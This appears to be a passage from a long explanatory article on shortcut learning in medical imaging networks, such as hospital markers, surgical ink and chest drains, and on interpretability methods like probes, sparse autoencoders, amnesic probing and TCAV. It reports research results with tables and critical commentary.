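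The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another data set, a simple feature could predict the label at most 95% of the time, while each of several complex features could predict it every time. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on new data. Networks trained with the simple feature as well scored about 95%, which fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature. Most of these networks fitted more than 99% of their training examples, which the simple feature alone could not achieve, so they had apparently memorised the exceptions instead of learning the complex features. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

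These experiments help explain why networks learn shortcuts. A letter in the corner of an x-ray has sharp edges and a fixed position, whereas pneumonia can be a faint haze almost anywhere in the lungs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading cues tend to be simple, but their data were artificial, and a digit and a truck may differ much more than two signs of arthritis do. Which cues are easier to learn also depends on the images. Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on shape than on texture, but earlier research had found the opposite in networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

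Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that the earlier evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. They proposed a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can harm some groups because they are harder for the network to learn, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a feature's complexity is only one of several properties that affect how networks represent it.

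### Networks that differ only by chance

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. The random seed, a number that developers choose arbitrarily, determines both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how much such arbitrary choices matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

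D'Amour et al. (2020) trained networks repeatedly for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which can compare results between groups of patients, use data from a different source, or alter individual inputs. In every application, networks with similar scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests. Even networks that differed only in their seeds could learn different shortcuts.

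The scanner marker causes a different kind of failure, because the most accurate classifier for the training hospital has to use it. Training again with another seed would not help, and avoiding the marker would lower accuracy at that hospital by five percentage points. In an underspecified problem, a network that uses the right cue can score as well as the others, but the ordinary test doesn't show which network that is. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how retrained networks perform on stress tests. If they all get worse in the same way, the training data are probably misleading, and the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. A wide spread in their results points to underspecification.

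Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest how both a cue's simplicity and the random seed can affect which cue a network learns. They measured how similarly two networks trained on the same task represent a set of images. The average similarity was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for networks trained to recognise texture, the harder task. Training may therefore reach the same result almost every time if one cue is much easier, and vary more if all the useful cues are hard. However, these scores compare whole representations, and do not show which of two competing cues a network uses.

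### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a cue similar to the scanner marker in chest x-rays. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of x-rays labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained networks on x-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured the AUC on held-out x-rays.

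| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' x-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed x-rays, but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. The mixed score was higher because the AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and a network can rank many of the mixed pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Going by the counts for the whole collection, about 73% of those pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Ranking the x-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the x-rays from each hospital.

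To find out whether pneumonia networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In the others, the rates were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, or 9.9% and 0.1%. The network trained on equal rates did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own two hospitals. Networks trained on very unequal rates did better than it on new patients from those hospitals, but not in Indiana.

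Because the researchers changed only the rates, this experiment is good evidence that the networks used features of the x-rays that reveal the hospital, but it doesn't identify those features. The comparison with Indiana is also imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana x-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 in the table is 0.745 to 0.885. People labelled the Indiana x-rays, while software extracted most of the other labels from radiologists' reports, so differences in labelling may account for part of the gap. The networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

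### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks for detecting the disease in chest x-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that the training data for such networks had an extreme version of the hospital problem. If all the x-rays with COVID-19 come from one collection and all those without it from another, every difference between the collections predicts the disease perfectly. In 2021 they published an audit of hundreds of networks. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that they built these networks themselves as variations on a typical published design.

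The networks did well on held-out x-rays from their own data set, but their accuracy fell by half on x-rays from a second data set that represented new hospitals, according to the university's Allen School of computer science. The researchers then trained networks on the second data set, which came from a single region and seemed less likely to contain such differences, but these networks also did much worse on outside data.

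The researchers looked for the cues in three ways. First, they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Next, they trained generative networks to make x-rays without COVID-19 look like x-rays with it, and vice versa. The original classifiers usually misclassified the altered images, so the changes included features that the classifiers used. Finally, they swapped the text markers between x-rays with and without COVID-19, and found that the classifiers' performance depended on the markers.

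The swap is the most specific of these tests because it changes the text without changing the lungs. A saliency map shows a location but not what the network detects there, and a generated image may change many things at once. DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and two colleagues later used generated images to audit five dermatology classifiers. Janizek told Physics World that changing the data made a large difference in the COVID-19 audit, while changing the network's design made little. DeGrave thought that few if any hospitals used such networks for patient care, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

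### Cues that radiologists ignore

A cue that doctors don't use is not necessarily a shortcut. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared ten radiologists with five networks on 720 breast-screening exams. The researchers used nine levels of blur, from none to severe, to remove increasing amounts of fine detail from the mammograms.

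For microcalcifications, white specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it affected only the networks. The networks were using fine detail that the radiologists did not need, and much of it lay outside the areas the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. This difference between the radiologists and the networks disappeared when the researchers analysed both kinds of lesion together.

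This fine detail might be a trace of the equipment, or a real sign of cancer that radiologists have not learned to see. Blurring can't distinguish these possibilities. But networks trained on blurred mammograms separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases equally well at every degree of blur, so networks can do this without the fine detail.

### Cues that doctors leave behind

Some cues predict a disease because a doctor has already suspected or found it. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a mole they intend to remove. According to D'Amour and colleagues, Winkler and others reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on this ink. Makino and colleagues add that the network was part of a product with European approval as a medical device, and that its false-positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. *Discrimination Between Invasive and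 In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes the same error, in which the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious if there was ink next to them.

The ink is informative because a dermatologist who draws it may know things the photograph doesn't show, such as how the mole feels or how the patient says it has changed. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the most accurate network for such training data would have to use the ink. But a network meant to help doctors decide whether a mole is suspicious has to work before anyone has made that decision and marked the mole.

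How well ink predicts the diagnosis depends on which moles doctors mark. The study of invasive and in situ melanomas kept photographs with ink because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal. Its network had to distinguish melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not, so ink on all of them would not have helped. The researchers still saw a risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

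Chest drains cause a similar problem in the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to let out the air around the lung, so an x-ray that shows one usually comes from a patient they have already diagnosed. Suppose 70% of the x-rays with a collapsed lung show a drain and no other x-rays do. A network that detects only drains would then find 70% of the cases and raise no false alarms. It would do just as well at any other hospital where doctors treat patients the same way, so the kind of external test that revealed the flaws in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks would not reveal this one. But the network would miss every patient whose collapsed lung nobody had noticed yet, and those patients need it most. Testing it on x-rays taken before treatment would reveal the problem.

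### Looking for shortcuts before training

Researchers discovered the drains and the ink after networks had learned to use them. A group from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration has developed a method, G-AUDIT, to look for possible shortcuts in the data before a network learns them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. News reports in July and August 2026, including ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), brought the method to wider attention.

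G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores. An attribute has high utility if knowing it makes the diagnosis less uncertain, and high detectability if a network can predict it from the image. If A is the attribute, Y the diagnosis and Â the network's prediction of A, the scores are

utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = I(A; Â)

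where H measures uncertainty and I measures how much information two quantities share. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the scores for the agreement that would arise by chance. Before that adjustment, the scanner marker in the example above would have a utility of 0.71 bits and the true sign 0.53, out of a maximum of 1. A disease can also reveal an attribute indirectly, for instance if a network recognises a cancer and guesses that the patient is old. When the disease shapes the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each diagnosis to predict the attribute.

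The researchers applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which they sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
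| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original size of the image had the highest scores on both measures. Neither has any medical connection with cancer, but both can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the images must have retained some trace of their original size. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If some images come from a cancer clinic, where staff often place a ruler beside a tumour, and others come from a general clinic with a different camera, a network can learn to associate the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera with cancer.

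Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial mark to the images and varying how well it predicted the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark predicted the diagnosis in the training images as well as the year or the image size did, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This approximates the worst case, because the mark was fully visible and always misleading in the test.

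The scores do not distinguish a shortcut from a real sign. An atypical pigment network should also have high utility and high detectability, so an expert has to decide which of the flagged attributes are legitimate. The audit also misses anything that nobody recorded, so it could flag surgical ink only if someone had noted which images contain it. An earlier, image-only version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly invisible artifacts in tests with hundreds of trained networks.

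Zech and colleagues reduced the influence of the hospital by giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, so Unberath was too pessimistic in telling The Jerusalem Post that developers "have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction". But an audit of the data can't determine which cues a particular network will use. Drenkow and colleagues also examined a network trained to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict the year of the image, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.98. The network therefore encoded the year, but this test doesn't show whether its diagnoses depended on the year.

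## Are the indicators encoded in networks that were never taught them?

Researchers can use probes to look for signs such as bone spurs in a network trained only on diagnoses. A probe can be a new last layer, like the one Drenkow and colleagues trained to predict the year of an image.

### How to probe a network

The researcher first freezes the trained network, so that its weights can no longer change, then runs a set of images through it and records the activations at one layer. Experts have already scored the indicator in the same images. The probe, which is usually linear, predicts their score from the activations:

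ĉ = v · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, v holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant and ĉ is the predicted score. Researchers fit the probe by choosing v and b so that ĉ is as close as possible to the experts' scores, then test it on images from other patients. If it predicts the indicator well there, the activations contain information about the indicator, because the probe has no other input.

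Researchers prefer simple probes, such as linear models, because a powerful probe could learn to detect the indicator on its own from any layer that preserved most of the image. TCAV, a method for testing whether a network's output depends on an indicator, also starts with a linear model.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained one network only to grade knees, and others of a similar design to predict the ten scored signs as well. They then fitted linear probes for the signs at several layers of the grade-only network and kept the best layer, at the end of its convolutional part. They tested on 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. They ran a similar comparison on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as the indicators.

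| Network | Error in knee grade | Error in knee signs | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, with probes for the indicators | 0.44 | 0.68 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Indicators first, then the label | 0.42 | 0.53 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Indicators and label together | 0.42 | 0.54 | 19.9% | 3.1% |

The knee errors are root mean squared errors. The researchers merged grades 0 and 1, so the grades run from 0 to 3. They also rescaled each sign so that always guessing its average would give an error of about 1. The average correlation between predicted and actual signs was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the networks that had learned the signs. For the bird attributes, the F1 scores were 0.77 and 0.92.

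With an error of 0.68, the probes accounted for a little over half of the variation in the signs, compared with about 72% for the networks trained on the signs. The grade-only network therefore partially encoded the signs. It graded knees about as well as the others, so grading did not require the missing information. One possible reason is that the ten signs are five signs scored separately on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and a network can grade a knee without encoding which side has the spur.

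A linear probe can also miss information that is present. The bird network identifies the right species in 82.5% of the photographs, and Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. For those photographs, looking up the predicted species in a table of attributes would therefore give every attribute correctly. Even if the predicted species differed from the true one in half of its attributes in all the other photographs, the overall error would be about 9%, no worse than the probe's. Species that the network confuses are probably more alike than that. The network's output therefore contains at least as much information about the attributes as the linear probe recovered.

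### What the diagnosis alone reveals

The bird example also shows that a probe can succeed just because an indicator is correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose a sign is present in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the last layer of a network encodes the diagnosis perfectly but nothing else. A probe can predict "present" for every sick patient and "absent" for every healthy one, and be right 90% of the time. Yet the layer's activations are the same for sick patients with the sign as for sick patients without it.

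The probe therefore has to do better than a prediction from the diagnosis alone. If c is the sign, h the activations and y the diagnosis, the condition is

I(c; h | y) > 0

which means that the activations tell someone who already knows the diagnosis something more about the sign. One way to check this is to test the probe only on sick patients. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because "present" is still the right answer for 90% of them. The AUC is more useful. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the probe in the example has an AUC of 0.90 overall, but 0.50 among the sick.

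Another way is to shuffle the sign's labels among patients with the same diagnosis and fit a second probe to the shuffled labels. This probe can learn how common the sign is in each diagnosis, but nothing else about it. If the original probe does better, the activations contain information about the sign beyond the diagnosis. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, shuffling labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

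Koh and colleagues instead compared their probes with networks that had been taught the signs. In their knee data, much about the signs can be predicted from the grade, partly because zeros were entered for participants who never reached grade 2. A network that encoded only the grade would therefore achieve some of the 0.72 correlation, but the comparison does not show how much.

Even among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could detect a spur better than chance when the network has no separate record of it. The network might compute only an overall severity, which will tend to be higher in sick patients with a spur than in those without. A stricter baseline predicts the sign from the network's own output instead of the true diagnosis.

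In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on 10,015 dermoscopic images labelled with seven diagnoses but no signs. They built it on DINOv3, a network pretrained on natural photographs, and left DINOv3's weights fixed. The classifier groups its internal features into six axes, each of which contrasts some diagnoses with others. Dermatologists had separately marked five structures, including pigment networks, streaks and globules, on 2,590 lesions. A lesion's positions on the six axes predicted these structures with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. The classifier had therefore encoded some information about the structures beyond the diagnosis, though an AUC of 0.69 is modest.

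The same researchers got a clearer result from a classifier they trained with a single label for three successive stages of immature white blood cells. Within that class, the cells' positions on one axis had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their true stage. The classifier's relative scores for "immature" and "mature" had a correlation of only 0.06 with the stage, so the order did not simply come from its output.

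Huang and colleagues built the classifier so that each diagnosis score equals a constant plus the sum of the axes' contributions. The axes therefore affect the decision. But an axis that correlates with streaks may also respond to other things, and the researchers acknowledge that no axis is guaranteed to match a single clinical variable. The results are evidence that the classifier encodes the structures, but they do not establish whether it uses them. Part of this encoding may also come from DINOv3, whose features could have captured streaks before anyone trained the classifier on diagnoses.

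### Probes that memorise

A probe may also succeed by memorising answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this using ELMo, a language model, and probes that predict a word's part of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can memorise the answer, even if the activations don't encode grammar.

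To measure this, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags. They call predicting these tags a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
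| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to encode grammar best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

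*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success with random tags comes entirely from the probe. Its own probe reached 74.48% on such tags, which made it look unselective, but another test in the same paper contradicted that result. Activations that make it easy to identify a word also make it easier to learn that word's random tag.

In medical imaging, the closest equivalent of a recurring word is a recurring patient. The Osteoarthritis Initiative x-rayed the same knees at several visits, and a probe could have memorised some of them. Koh and colleagues never put the same patient in both the training and the test data, so this could not inflate their results.

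Comparing a probe with one fitted to random labels does not, however, show whether it relies on the diagnosis. In the example above, a probe fitted to random labels would be right for about 50% of new patients and the probe for the sign would be right for 90%, so the sign probe's selectivity would be 40 points even though the layer encodes only the diagnosis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as an indication that a network encodes the property. That inference is unreliable for any sign that is much more common in one diagnosis than in another.

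### Lung nodules without attribute labels

Researchers can probe a finished network, or they can train the same network with and without the indicators and compare the results. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023) took the second approach in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, which studied lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Radiologists had rated each nodule's malignancy from 1 to 5 and scored eight attributes, such as how round it was and how sharp its margin was. The network had eight groups of 16 activations, and training tied each group to one attribute.

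| Share of training nodules with attribute labels | Malignancy accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 90.2% |
| None | 92.4% |

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' rating, and they excluded nodules with an average rating of exactly 3. The difference between 93.0% and 92.4% is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the network could judge malignancy just as well without attribute labels. But Gallée and colleagues add that people could then no longer understand its internal features.

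They state this in a single sentence and report neither a probe nor a test with human readers. One would expect this result from re-mixed activations, because without attribute labels nothing ties a particular group of activations to roundness. The network may still have retained the attributes. It was also trained to redraw the nodule's outline from the same activations, which requires some information about shape, so a probe for roundness might well have succeeded.

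### Networks pretrained on images and reports

Many recent medical models begin with an encoder, a large network that has already learned to turn images into useful activations. Some encoders learn from images alone, and others from images paired with text. Encoders that learn from text are a less clear case of networks that were never taught the indicators. Radiologists name calcifications and effusions in their reports, so an encoder that learns to match scans to reports is taught something about these findings, even without a separate label for each.

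Linear probes in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* reached a mean AUC of 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 bone and joint findings. These figures are evidence that the model encodes the findings, but not that it learned them from diagnoses or that it uses them.

*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, by Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), examines how many activations such a probe needs. They used PILLAR-0, an image-and-text model whose encoder summarises a chest CT scan in 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, they chose the ten channels that best separated scans with the finding from scans without it. On 1,564 new scans, linear probes on these ten channels had a mean AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.793 for probes on all the channels.

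A few channels are thus enough to predict a finding, but they may not be specific to it. Nine of the ten channels for calcified coronary arteries are also among the ten for calcified artery walls. Patients often have both conditions, and a channel that tracked age would help predict either.

The researchers also set each finding's ten channels to zero and recalculated the probes' scores. The AUC for that finding fell by only 0.006 on average, and the AUC for other findings fell by 0.00003. The abstract describes the finding's score as collapsing, but the remaining channels evidently contained almost the same information. This experiment also tested the researchers' own probes rather than any decision PILLAR-0 makes, so it doesn't show whether PILLAR-0 uses the information it encodes.

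### Naming single neurons

Some methods look for indicators without expert scores. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) named individual neurons in Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. They found the 100 mammograms that activated each neuron most strongly, then used Mammo-CLIP's own matching of images and text to find which of 763 words and phrases fitted those mammograms best. They counted a phrase as encoded if its similarity to a neuron was at least the average for that neuron's layer.

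By this standard, the encoder had learned 240 of the 369 phrases about mammography. It had also learned 58 of the 394 everyday words for materials, objects, colours and natural things, which suggests that the standard is lenient. Some of the medical names are doubtful too. The five best names for one neuron all contained "calcification", but one of them was "stable calcification", and recognising that requires comparing images from different dates. The researchers suspect that the method sometimes responds to a keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase. However, six phrases about architectural distortion, a subtle sign of breast cancer, did not meet the standard.

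Further training on a single label had mixed effects. An encoder trained to detect suspicious calcifications matched more names for types of calcification than before, while one trained to grade breast density matched slightly fewer phrases about density. These results are all correlations between neurons and phrases. They give some support to the idea that the networks encode the indicators, but no evidence that the networks use them, because the researchers did not alter the neurons.

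### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to name if each responds to several things, like the units that mixed bone spurs with narrowing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures without labels. It converts the activations h into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

z = max(0, W h)

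ĥ = V z

Training chooses the weights W and V to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. λ controls the strength of this penalty. Each column of V gives the direction of one feature in the activations, and developers usually fix the length of these directions at 1.

In the earlier example, the two units had activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, where h₁ was the spur score and h₂ the narrowing score. A knee with a spur score of 3 and no narrowing has activations of 3 and 3. An autoencoder with one feature for each unit would have a penalty proportional to 3 + 3 = 6 for this knee. A single spur feature, in the diagonal direction, would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty proportional to 3√2 ≈ 4.2. A separate feature for spurs therefore reduces the total penalty, provided that enough knees have spurs without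 narrowing. If the two signs always occurred together in the same proportion, one feature for the combination would give a lower penalty.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) shows this sharing in real data from prostate cancer. It describes an autoencoder with 2,048 features for microscope images of prostate tissue. The researchers linked features to six patterns that experts had drawn on the images. Two of the patterns shared most of their features with a third, because the patterns tended to occur together in the drawings. The researchers named only 69 features. The other 1,979 may include features for staining differences, normal tissue and recognisable patterns outside the six. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) notes that the training loss does not guarantee that features will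 match human concepts, although they often do.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of two encoders for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The encoders were DINOv3 and BiomedParse, which was specialised for medical images. Just ten features recovered 82.4% of the original AUC for recognising anatomy with DINOv3 and 87.8% with BiomedParse.

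They also included a version of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of its autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as accurately as those of the trained version, but reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained encoders' full activations. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

Wesp and colleagues named the features by having a vision-language model describe the images that activated each one. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description from five for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse. The features encoded properties such as body region, type of scan and viewing direction. The images showed normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about signs of disease, and it didn't test whether any decision used the features.

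*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) tested whether classifiers' outputs depend on particular features by setting some features to zero. Its autoencoder extracted 16,384 features from a version of Mammo-CLIP trained to detect suspicious calcifications, and Nakka used it to examine classifiers for both calcifications and masses. In several cases, keeping only about ten of the most active features for each class left the AUC almost unchanged. Setting more than ten of the top features to zero reduced it sharply. The classifiers' outputs therefore depended on this small group of features.

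Seven of the ten top features for calcifications were strongly active inside the areas that experts had marked. Another prominent feature responded to the background, whether or not the breast contained suspicious calcifications. Nakka concludes that background features influence the decision. But the test switched off whole groups of features, so it does not show how much any single feature contributed. The classifiers were also trained on labels for the indicators themselves, so the experiment does not show whether a network trained only to diagnose cancer would use calcifications.

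## Does the decision depend on an encoded indicator?

To test whether a network uses a bone spur that it encodes, researchers can change the activations and see how the output changes, or calculate how the output would respond to a small change. This is usually easier than editing the spur out of the x-ray, but they need to know which change in the activations corresponds only to the spur.

### Removing an indicator from the activations

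One test is to delete the information and see whether the network gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. It covered six properties of words, including a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, and whether it begins or ends a phrase.

To remove a property, they fitted a linear probe for it and then erased the directions that the probe relied on. For a single direction v of length 1, the calculation is

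h′ = h − (v · h) v

After this step v · h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Other directions may still contain some information about it. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe to the altered activations, erased its directions as well, and repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. They then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

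| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
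| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five, so the predictions depended on something in the erased directions. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

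The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them meant removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so most of the drop in performance is weak evidence that the network relies on grammar.

The result for phrase boundaries is also specific to one layer and one version of the task. In the table, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. In this version, the middle layers depended most on phrase boundaries.

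Elazar and colleagues warn against reading their results as strictly causal. Their probes were linear, so later layers could sometimes recover a property that the researchers had erased. The procedure can also remove too much, because a probe uses anything that correlates with the property. In a knee network, erasing the directions that predict spurs might also erase part of how the network measures the joint gap. Its grades would then become less accurate even if it had never used spurs.

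An image network trained only on high-level labels also encoded features that barely affected its output. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) studied a detector trained to classify faces as real or manipulated. They decomposed the activations of one layer into 16 directions, without using any labels for facial features. Some directions pushed the output towards "fake" and others towards "real", but four had a negligible effect even though the features they represented were present in the images.

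They then transplanted the 16 values from one image into the activations of another. The detector's answer matched its answer for the donor image in 87% of cases, although many would have matched anyway because there were only two possible answers. This intervention changes all 16 values together, so it does not test any one of them. The researchers also took the directions from the network's activations and named them afterwards by looking at faces.

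### How TCAV works

Medical studies more often use TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which measures the effect of a very small step instead of a deletion. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists it among the current methods for explaining networks in terms that pathologists recognise.

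The researcher collects images with the indicator and images without it; 30 of each can be enough for a simple concept. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector (CAV). This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of activations and points towards the set from images with the indicator.

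Next, the researcher takes images of one class, such as melanoma. Let h be the activations for an image x and s(h) the melanoma score that the later layers compute from them. If v is the CAV, the sensitivity of the score to the indicator is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [ s(h + εv) − s(h) ] / ε = ∇s(h) · v

The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. A positive S(x) means that a tiny step along the CAV raises the melanoma score for this image. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma images for which this holds:

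TCAV = (number of melanoma images with S(x) > 0) / (number of melanoma images)

A linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, even randomly chosen ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random comparison images each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which S(x) is positive, regardless of its size. If S(x) is 0.001 for every melanoma, the score is 1. If it is 10 for half of them and −0.001 for the rest, the score is 0.5. In many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last inner layer, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image. Almost any vector there, including a random one, then has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, so the scores are informative only when compared over many vectors.

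Changing an indicator slightly can also have a different effect from removing it. Suppose a network adds one grade to any knee whose spur exceeds a certain size. If the spur is already much larger than that, enlarging it slightly doesn't change the grade, so the derivative is zero, but removing the spur would lower the grade.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose use of cues they could verify. They trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were right. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each had relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people shown saliency maps for the same kind of networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

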